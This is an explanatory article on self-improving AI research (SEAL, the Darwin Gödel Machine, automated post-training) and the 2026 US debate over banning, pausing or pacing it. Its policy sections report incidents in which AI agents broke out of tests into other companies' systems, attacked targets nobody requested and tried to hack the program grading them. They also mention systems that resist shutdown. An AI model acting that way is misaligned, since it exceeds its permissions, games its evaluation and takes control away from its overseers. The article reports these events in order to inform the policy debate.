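# Self-Improving AI: Should the Research Wait for the Law?

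## What self-adapting and self-improving AI systems are

A self-improving AI system helps produce a better version of itself or of the system that will replace it. Some do so on a small scale, rewriting their own instructions or program code and keeping the rewrites that score higher on a test. At the companies that train the most capable models, AI systems also write software and run experiments for the next model. There are three positions on whether such research should go ahead before laws are made for it: that it should stop until those laws exist, that it should slow down while legislators write them, or that it should proceed, relying on existing law to deal with what goes wrong.

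In November 2026 Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay proposing five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that US legislation had largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. It is not obvious what such a law would apply to, because people use "self-improvement" for processes that have little in common.

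### Five processes under one name

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. By itself it turns one text into another. To turn it into an agent, engineers put it in a loop with tools, a memory and standing instructions (the prompt), so that it can act, look at the result and act again. Engineers call everything around the model the harness, or scaffolding. A change to the system can therefore be in the weights or in any part of the harness. It matters which part changes, who or what decides that the change is an improvement, and whether a person reviews it.

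| Process | What changes | What judges the change | Where a human stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system revises its own output | One answer | The model's own criticism, or an outside check | Receives the answer |
| A system adapts in use | Its memory, prompts, tools or weights | A score, or success on later tasks | Sets the tasks and the score, audits outcomes |
| Evolutionary search over an agent's code | The agent's program, over many generations | An automatic test | Writes the search procedure, picks the test, audits outcomes |
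| AI helps human AI researchers | The code, data and experiments behind the next model | Tests, automated reviewers and the researchers | Chooses the problems and decides which results to trust |
| Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) | The whole successor model | The AI system | Takes no part in the building; may still oversee it |

Output revision is the mildest case. The model drafts an answer, criticises it and writes another, but the model itself is unchanged when the task ends. Whether this helps depends on where the criticism comes from. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, emphasises an earlier finding by Jie Huang and colleagues that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Programming is well suited to revision because tests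 provide that feedback, and a failed test points to something definite to fix.

An agent that adapts in use may store notes on past tasks, revise its own prompt, or write itself a "skill", a written procedure with some code attached that it can load again later. These changes accumulate in files that a person can open and read. Chen and colleagues report that on SkillsBench, a test of such skills, those written by humans raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain. Much of the research since has tried to close that gap.

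### A model that updates its own weights

Changing a model's weights takes more work, because someone has to prepare the training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model prepares its own.

The model receives a passage of text and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of things that follow from the passage. A standard routine for further training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then turns the old weights θ into new ones:

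θ′ = SFT(θ, self-edit)

The inner loop ends when the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop samples many self-edits, which are like study notes the model writes for itself, tries each one, and trains the model to write more of the kind that worked. In the simplest version, a self-edit earns a reward of 1 if the model does better after the update than before, and 0 otherwise.

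The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and only 33.5% after training on the raw passage. When it also trained on notes it had written before any practice, it scored 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop it scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the self-edits chose training settings instead of facts, and the share that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. This result deserves less weight because the experiment used eight test puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked only puzzles that a model of this size could solve with the right settings.

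People still controlled most of the process. They supplied the passages and questions and wrote the update routine, which the model could not alter. As the updates accumulated, the model gradually got worse at questions about earlier passages. SEAL's self-edits contain only training data and training settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, defines a self-edit much more generally, as any executable procedure by which a system intends to change itself so that its future version does better, which could include arbitrary code that rebuilds the harness.

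### Evolving an agent's code

The idea that a machine might rewrite itself is much older than any machine that could. Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic argument in 1965, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes it. Suppose a machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good's argument included no mechanism, but Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical one in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will raise its expected utility, meaning its average success by whatever measure its designer has chosen.

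The need to prove that a change would help also kept the Gödel machine theoretical. For example, whether an extra tool for running tests would improve a programming agent depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained, and a tool that helps one agent may confuse another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded that such proofs are impossible in practice, and they replaced the proof with a test of whether the agent scores better after the change.

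Their system, the DGM for short, begins with a single coding agent. It consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model's weights stay frozen throughout, and only the program around it evolves. One round of the search goes like this:

1. The search procedure draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores come up more often, and agents that already have many working offspring come up less often, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
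2. The parent reads the logs of its own test run and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. The parent receives its own proposal back as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The child takes a test. It first attempts 10 programming tasks, which show whether it can still edit code at all, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's best two goes on to 200.
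5. If the child's code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive. Otherwise the procedure discards it.

A child agent does not have to beat its parent to be kept in the archive. Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep mediocre agents that might turn out to be useful ancestors, and this seems to have worked. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench included two that scored below their own parents.

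After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model was the same at the beginning and the end, so all of the gain came from the program around it. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace part of its text, while the first agent had to view and overwrite whole files. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

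Two comparison runs tested whether the gains came from self-improvement or just from a lot of trial and error. In one, the original agent made every modification, so the agent making the changes never got better at it; progress was quick at first and then tapered off. In the other, there was no archive and each agent built on the latest version, so one bad change hampered everything after it. Both runs did worse than the full system. The gains also carried over to a different model and a different test. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%, and an agent that had evolved on SWE-bench alone scored 28.9% on Polyglot.

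Commercial systems of the time scored higher than the DGM's best agent, and models have since saturated SWE-bench, according to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. The score is no longer remarkable, but the DGM is still interesting because it showed that the loop works at all. The loop also relied on a good deal of human design. The researchers chose the benchmarks, confined the agents to isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes, and wrote the rules, which no agent could change, for the archive and the choice of parents. They also assumed that an agent that gets better at programming tasks gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible for a programming agent, but it would be harder to defend in a field where the daily work and the self-modification require different skills.

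Researchers have since changed several of the parts that the DGM held fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search by the productivity of all an agent's descendants instead of the agent's own score. Live-SWE-Agent has no separate breeding period and changes its own tools while it works on a task. Hyperagents can also modify the procedure that produces their modifications, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Chen and colleagues discuss, lets the test evolve along with the agents, on the grounds that a fixed test stops being informative once the agents outgrow it.

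### From helping researchers to replacing them

None of these systems builds a new language model from scratch. AI developers do that work, and they use AI mainly as an assistant. A person decides what to find out, and the AI system writes the code, runs the experiment and reports back. The word "self" fits this work only loosely, since the model doing the work doesn't change and the improvement goes into a later one. Salvaggio asks what the "self" refers to at all. But the results do feed back into AI development. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that evolves algorithms much as the DGM evolves agents, found faster routines for the matrix multiplication on which AI models run, and Google used its discoveries in its own AI infrastructure.

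Anthropic describes an experiment in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the performance with only the weak supervisor, and the ceiling was the performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The problem was also close to ideal for an automatic system because progress could be scored between a floor and a ceiling, which is not true of most research questions.

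Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would remove people from the steps that still involve them. Anthropic defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, explains that a recursive function takes its own output as its next input, as when one asks who someone's parents are, then who their parents are, and so on. Similarly, one could ask a model for a better model, then ask that new model for another. Zittrain adds that somebody has to define "better". If each generation can also refine that definition, a model a few generations later could be very different from the first. The need to define "better" is also a reason to think the process is hard to start.

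Chen and colleagues judge that the nearest published thing is a system called A-Evolve-Training. It ran the whole post-training of a mid-sized language model, the later stage of training that shapes how an already capable model behaves. Over several weeks and four rounds, without human intervention, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, evaluated the results and decided what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87, and came 8th of about 4,000. Partway through, the system detected that its internal measure of progress kept reaching new highs while the outside score stayed the same, and it began to count a high internal score against a candidate. However, people had set the objective and the range of options, and post-training is only one stage in making a model.

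### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues propose classifying these systems by what they improve and who validates the improvement, which is more useful than the growing stock of terms like "self-refine" and "self-evolve". A system may improve its behaviour in use, its weights through a phase of training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process. A person may review each change ("human in the loop"), an automatic signal may decide while people audit the outcomes ("human on the loop"), or there may be no human review (a closed loop).

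From these answers they draw their main distinction, between bounded self-refinement and open-ended RSI. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, so the process converges and an observer can measure its progress. Open-ended RSI also changes the criteria or the machinery of improvement. It has no fixed external reference and can in principle develop in any direction. SEAL is bounded because the questions and answers come from outside the system. The DGM is also bounded because its benchmark never changes, although its agents do become better at modifying themselves. Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine each let one of the fixed parts change, which brings them closer to open-ended RSI.

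"Open-ended" and "without humans" mean different things. A-Evolve-Training ran unattended for weeks but was still bounded, because people had fixed its objective. Anthropic defines full RSI by who does the designing and building, and doesn't specify who sets the standard of success. In principle, a company could hand over all of that work and still set the standard itself. It is less clear whether the standard would still measure what people care about after several generations of models had trained against it.

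Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall on the bounded side, with a human on the loop. This is some evidence about the state of the field, but weaker than the number suggests. Only one person checked and corrected the sorting of the papers, and most of the papers are less than a year old. More importantly, Chen and colleagues can see the leading companies' work only when it is published, and those companies probably have the most advanced loops.

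### What the developers say exists

There is little evidence on this beyond the developers' own statements, which mostly agree on the main point. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote of full RSI, "We are not there yet", and added that it is not inevitable. It also reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, has since attributed most of a recent doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve to the use of AI in research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, says that the automation of AI research "has only just begun" and that recursive improvement can take many forms short of full automation, such as AI systems that curate the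 training data for the next generation.

The November statements are similar. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a rather hostile write-up, reports that Amodei's essay describes full RSI as beyond today's AI but possibly achievable in the near future. Earlier that month, according to Punto Informatico's *Dario Amodei*, Anthropic said it did not expect it to be safe to let Claude build the next frontier models without meaningful human oversight and understanding.

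Other executives suggest that AI is further along. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, thinks the scientific and technical problems of growing capabilities are very probably solved already. Kilpatrick's remark need not contradict Amodei's, because several companies have AI that speeds up the making of better AI, which is recursive improvement in the broad sense. No developer claims to have full RSI, in which a model makes its successor alone. Wang's claim is bolder and fits poorly with what Anthropic says about its own models, which execute a well-specified experiment at least as well as skilled people but fall well short of them in choosing what to work on. The company says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that judgement.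 It expects research to speed up even if they cannot, because choosing the direction is only a small part of the work.

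## The case for law first

Someone can accept that no company has full RSI, and even doubt that any ever will, but still want the research to stop until there is a law for it. If a self-improving system escaped its developers' control, a law passed afterwards might come too late to help. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, who compares AI developers to drivers racing towards a cliff. At that point, he says, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes."

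Some prominent AI researchers hold similar views. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI, among the signatories. Bengio has also called for a ban on full RSI.

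A few people inside the companies agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Another supporter, Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, said, speaking only for himself, that the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These statements carry some weight because they run against the speakers' career interests, but the views of a handful of employees don't show what the whole profession believes.

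### From risk to permission

The supporters rarely set their argument out in full. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Losing control of a self-improving system could be irreversible.
2. The process could move faster than any legislature.
3. The people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it.
4. Once a system has rewritten itself, nobody is clearly answerable for what it does.
5. When an activity has these features, the people who want to try it need permission first, and punishing them afterwards is not enough.

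The research should therefore wait until the law gives some public body the power to permit or refuse it. The claims about irreversibility and speed are empirical, so evidence could overturn them, while the claim that permission must come first is ethical. The claims about consent and answerability combine the fact that nobody asked the public with the moral judgement that somebody should have. An opponent can therefore dispute the facts, or accept them all and still deny that risks of this kind require permission.

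The case for law first rests mostly on the risk of harm that cannot be reversed. Societies regulate most products by trial and error. If a car has faulty brakes, the maker recalls it, the victims sue and the regulator tightens the standard. But this only works if someone can still take the product back, and nobody can recall an AI system that can resist being shut down. Sanders has warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These examples are weaker than the argument needs. Engineers and regulators learned from Chernobyl, for instance. The case for stopping before the first accident depends on the possibility of something worse, such as the catastrophe that Scholz expects.

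It also depends on the framework doing some good. Let *p* be the probability of an irreversible loss if the research goes ahead now, and *q* the probability if it goes ahead later under a legal framework. Let *L* be the size of the loss and *D* the cost of the delay, for example in medicines that arrive later. On a simple expected-value calculation, waiting is worthwhile when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *D*

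If the loss would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, the framework has to lower the probability by only a little over 0.1 percentage points for waiting to be worthwhile, so supporters don't need to show that catastrophe is likely. But if the framework doesn't change the risk, *p* equals *q*, and waiting causes a harmful delay with no benefit. With a large enough *L*, the same formula would also justify banning almost any technology for which someone can imagine a disastrous outcome, so supporters need some evidence about *p*. They mostly cite the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other companies' systems. Those incidents are good evidence that containment can fail, but the agents were not improving themselves at the time.

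Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, notes that it took only four years to get from the first ChatGPT to models that, in his view, nobody can properly control. Sanders fears that Congress is "totally unprepared for the magnitude of the changes" (Noor, *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*).

Congress's slowness is an awkward argument for people who want it to write the rules, because a legislature that is too slow to follow AI may not produce a good framework either. The best reply is that slowness does harm only while the technology keeps changing. During a halt, legislators could take two years over the details, and the drawback would be a two-year delay. Congress would still have to act quickly once, to impose the halt, but a temporary halt is much simpler to write into law than a full set of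 safety rules.

The argument from consent is more about who gets to decide than about what might happen. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a statement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future". Doctors who run a medical trial must get volunteers' consent first and let them leave at any time, but nobody can leave an experiment whose failure would affect everyone on Earth.

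Taken literally, though, a duty to get everyone's consent would forbid nearly everything. Nobody obtained it for air travel or nuclear power. Democracies let elected representatives decide on the public's behalf, so the demand for consent becomes a demand for legislation. This is the best explanation of why a law is required, even though a company's own safety policy might lower the risk just as much. Legislation doesn't fully solve the problem of consent, since the US Congress has no mandate from people in Kenya or Indonesia, who would bear the same risk.

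A harder objection is that a patient with an untreatable disease hasn't consented to a delay in medical research either. To answer this, supporters must hold that exposing people to a danger requires their consent but withholding a possible benefit does not. Many people believe this, but someone who judges policies only by their outcomes will not, and for that person the argument from consent adds nothing to the inequality above.

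It would help to know what the public wants, but the votes so far were about data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that roughly 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in the November 2026 midterms, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

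In his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem of who is responsible for what learning machines do. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does because they could have foreseen and prevented it. But a machine that keeps learning in use may come to behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that blaming either would then be unfair, so nobody would be responsible.

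The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small example of how the gap could arise. Its researchers chose the tests and the search procedure, but they did not write the final agent's features, which came from a line of earlier agents that each edited their own code. Still, the researchers decided to run the process, and the law often holds people liable for harm they could not foresee in detail, as with the owner of a wild animal that gets loose. Matthias himself thought that giving up learning machines was not a realistic option.

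One argument for requiring permission before the attempt comes from how other businesses are regulated. Casar complains that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". A food truck needs a permit before it serves its first customer, even if it has never made anyone ill. Casar has also criticized voluntary commitments that companies base on their own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry".

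Drug makers and aircraft makers need approval before they sell, but most software companies don't, and even an aircraft maker can do much of its research before it asks anyone. A ban on self-improvement research would apply much earlier, to the experiment itself. The anonymous web page *SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?* summarises a closer comparison by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. He likens recursive self-improvement to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. They need approval and must work in laboratories built for the level of danger. In both fields the research itself can cause the disaster, because the thing under study might escape. But a biologist who has approval may carry on, so the comparison supports licences and secure facilities better than it supports a permanent ban.

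The sponsors also argue that a law would only hold companies to what they have already promised. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI and Meta both said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer operate their systems safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments. Even if that is too harsh, a company that sets its own limit can also change it, and it has the most reason to do so when a competitor is about to overtake it.

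### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar turned this case into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the Senate introduction to 3 September, but on that day Sanders' office called the legislation "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet out.

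The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of superintelligence between 3 and 23 September. Their earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The later announcement describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

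A model that equals a competent professional at many kinds of office work might meet the first description but would not meet the second. The words about easy modification, which are missing from the later announcement, matter for self-improvement because a system that can rewrite itself might be below the threshold today and above it after a few rounds of changes.

The bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a less prominent clause that is probably more important for research on self-improvement than the headline ban. According to Roll Call, these characteristics include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or "modify its own functions". HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from Hong Kong, lists recursive self-improvement by name, along with evading shutdown and carrying out unauthorised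 cyberattacks.

Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. His announcement described it as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Both descriptions fit full RSI, which no developer claims to have. The clause's phrase "modify its own functions" is much broader and could also cover many university experiments, including SEAL, the small model that writes its own training notes. Depending on which reading prevailed, the clause could shut down a whole research field at once or apply to nothing that exists yet.

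The bill would also temporarily halt work on advanced AI in general. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until that department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

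As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads. A model with 70 billion weights would therefore cross the threshold after about 24 trillion tokens, and the 7-billion-weight model in the SEAL experiment after about ten times as many. So the pause would mainly affect frontier developers, and most academic work could continue unless the clause on precursors covered it.

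People could keep using models that were already public. But if the halt on modification and fine-tuning is as strict as it sounds, a developer who found a dangerous fault in a released model could not retrain the model to fix it. A workable pause would need an exception for repairs.

Once the pause ended, development would restart under a licensing system. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing a model and would need its approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, alter it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway, which assumes the system would not resist.

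Company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, as could individuals acting outside a company. Employees without decision-making power could face a ten-year ban from the industry, HK01 reports. A company could forfeit its intellectual property and other assets, and could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to its business. The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

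Making it an offence to build the prohibited system avoids much of the problem of answerability, because prosecutors would not have to work out who was to blame for something the system did after its tenth rewrite. They would still have to prove that the people in charge were reckless about what they were building, which could be difficult if a system acquired the forbidden ability unexpectedly.

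The bill had poor prospects in a Republican Congress and was still in committee when Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November. Its sponsors had already said that it should be a top priority if that happened. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and an original backer of the House bill, wrote the day after the election that a pause and a ban belong at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one in January 2027.

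A Democratic majority would not be enough to make the bill law. According to Common Dreams, President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers. The sponsors also lack the support of some natural allies. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised them for taking the danger seriously but said that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

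### Permanent bans and bans that can end

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a specified event occurs. Representative Ro Khanna of California has proposed a narrower conditional ban in his Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit RSI until federal safeguards exist.

Sanders also used an exit condition earlier in the year. On 25 March 2026, he introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026). The moratorium would last until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates the moratorium" (quoted in *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, Washington Examiner).

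| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | A new act of Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Training or modifying models above the computing threshold | A fully staffed department with safety rules in place |
| Khanna's bill | RSI | Federal safeguards |
| Future of Life Institute statement | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public buy-in |
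| Sanders's data-centre bill | Building or upgrading AI data centres | A comprehensive AI law that expressly ends the moratorium |

Some of these conditions would be much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether Congress has passed a law that ends a moratorium. "Broad scientific consensus" is much harder to check, because somebody would have to decide which scientists count and how many may disagree. AI safety is so contested that a determined minority could keep the ban in place for decades. The condition on the pause falls in between. Public records would show whether a department has issued rules, but large organisations hardly ever fill all their posts, so the law would need to specify how many posts must be filled or name an official to certify that the department is ready.

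The act would establish the department on paper, but the president would have to appoint its head, Congress would have to fund it, and its rules would have to survive in court. If any of these steps failed, a pause that legislators had passed as temporary would become an indefinite ban. A president who disliked AI could cause this by not appointing a head. *D* in the inequality would then grow from the value lost to a few years' delay to the value of everything the research would ever have produced.

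Sanders's answer is plainest in the data-centre bill, which would allow no construction without the law. By the same reasoning, if no public body can judge whether a self-improvement experiment is safe, that is a reason not to run it. A staff shortage at the agency that approves medicines doesn't entitle a drug company to start selling an untested one.

Supporters also reply that a pause would give developers a reason to want a regulator. At present a slow Congress suits them, because they can keep working while it debates. Under the pause, every month without a regulator would cost them money, and companies that have invested hundreds of billions of dollars would start lobbying for one. This is a real advantage of making the halt the default. But those companies would want a regulator quickly, and not necessarily a strict one. A president who favoured AI could meet the condition in full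 and end the pause within months by appointing a sympathetic head and issuing a few thin rules.

Legislators could set a deadline to keep the pause from lasting forever, but if the department wasn't ready by then, the research would restart with no framework. Supporters of law first would rather risk a pause that lasts too long, because a later Congress can end it, while a loss of control may be impossible to undo.

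## The case for slowing the research while laws are written

Many people who fear self-improving AI don't want to risk a halt that never ends. They would let the work continue more slowly until binding rules are ready, which they call "pacing". In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on how this differs from a pause. Eth compares a pause, which Sanders wants, to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car that is already going 65 miles an hour.

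In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that halting AI progress only to resume it later from a worse position would be a blunder. Pacing would instead let developers speed up when security and institutions can cope and slow down when they can't. He also thinks nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so the idea is easy to support but hard to defend in detail.

Slowing down has a smaller *D* than a halt in the inequality from the case for law first, because the benefits arrive months late instead of years. But it may also reduce the risk by less. Whether slowing down is the better policy depends mostly on how much a modest delay would improve safety.

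### From June to November 2026

In June, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic called for the industry to have an option to slow down together. The company thought AI progress was unlikely to stall by itself, the outcome that would give governments the most time to adapt. But it would slow down only if its rivals did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer at Tech Trenches, objects that a company can safely make such a promise because at least one rival will always refuse. That is probably right about the immediate effect, but a government can still learn from a conditional promise which companies would accept a rule that bound everyone.

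The same month, Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why he had not asked for binding rules sooner. In 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that later rules could draw on the disclosures. By June he thought the risks were definite enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was so good at finding security holes in software.

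One objection to putting the law first is that people who write safety rules need to know what can go wrong, and they learn much of that from systems that exist. This objection doesn't depend on foreign rivals or lost profits. A supporter of the Sanders–Casar bill could reply that the incidents of 2026 have already taught legislators enough to start writing rules. Amodei now agrees with that, but he and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the research should stop in the meantime.

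In June he proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's for certifying aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could bring on the other three sooner. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Anthropic published its own legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, which would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and have revenue or research spending above a set amount. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill uses the same computing threshold. The framework's financial threshold would exempt a university that managed a single very large training run.

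On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

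The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter didn't call for an immediate slowdown, so people who disagreed about the timing could all sign it, and the number of signatures doesn't measure support for slowing down at once. Some signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said companies must coordinate to slow down if people are to survive.

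OpenAI's leaders were also moving toward slower development, partly because their own agents had just broken into the AI company Hugging Face to score higher on a test. Sam Altman, the CEO, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. In September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed that no company had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies had shared safety standards.

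### What the extra time is for

The fullest argument for pacing came later that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast is only his opinion. It is easier to defend the underlying point that if agents get more capable while staying equally misaligned, the same kind of incident does more harm each time.

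He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult without government support, because competitors would have to agree on how fast to develop their products.

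Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a pause, which go back to 2023, made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for such faults would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do show these faults, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. He believes that spending another year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

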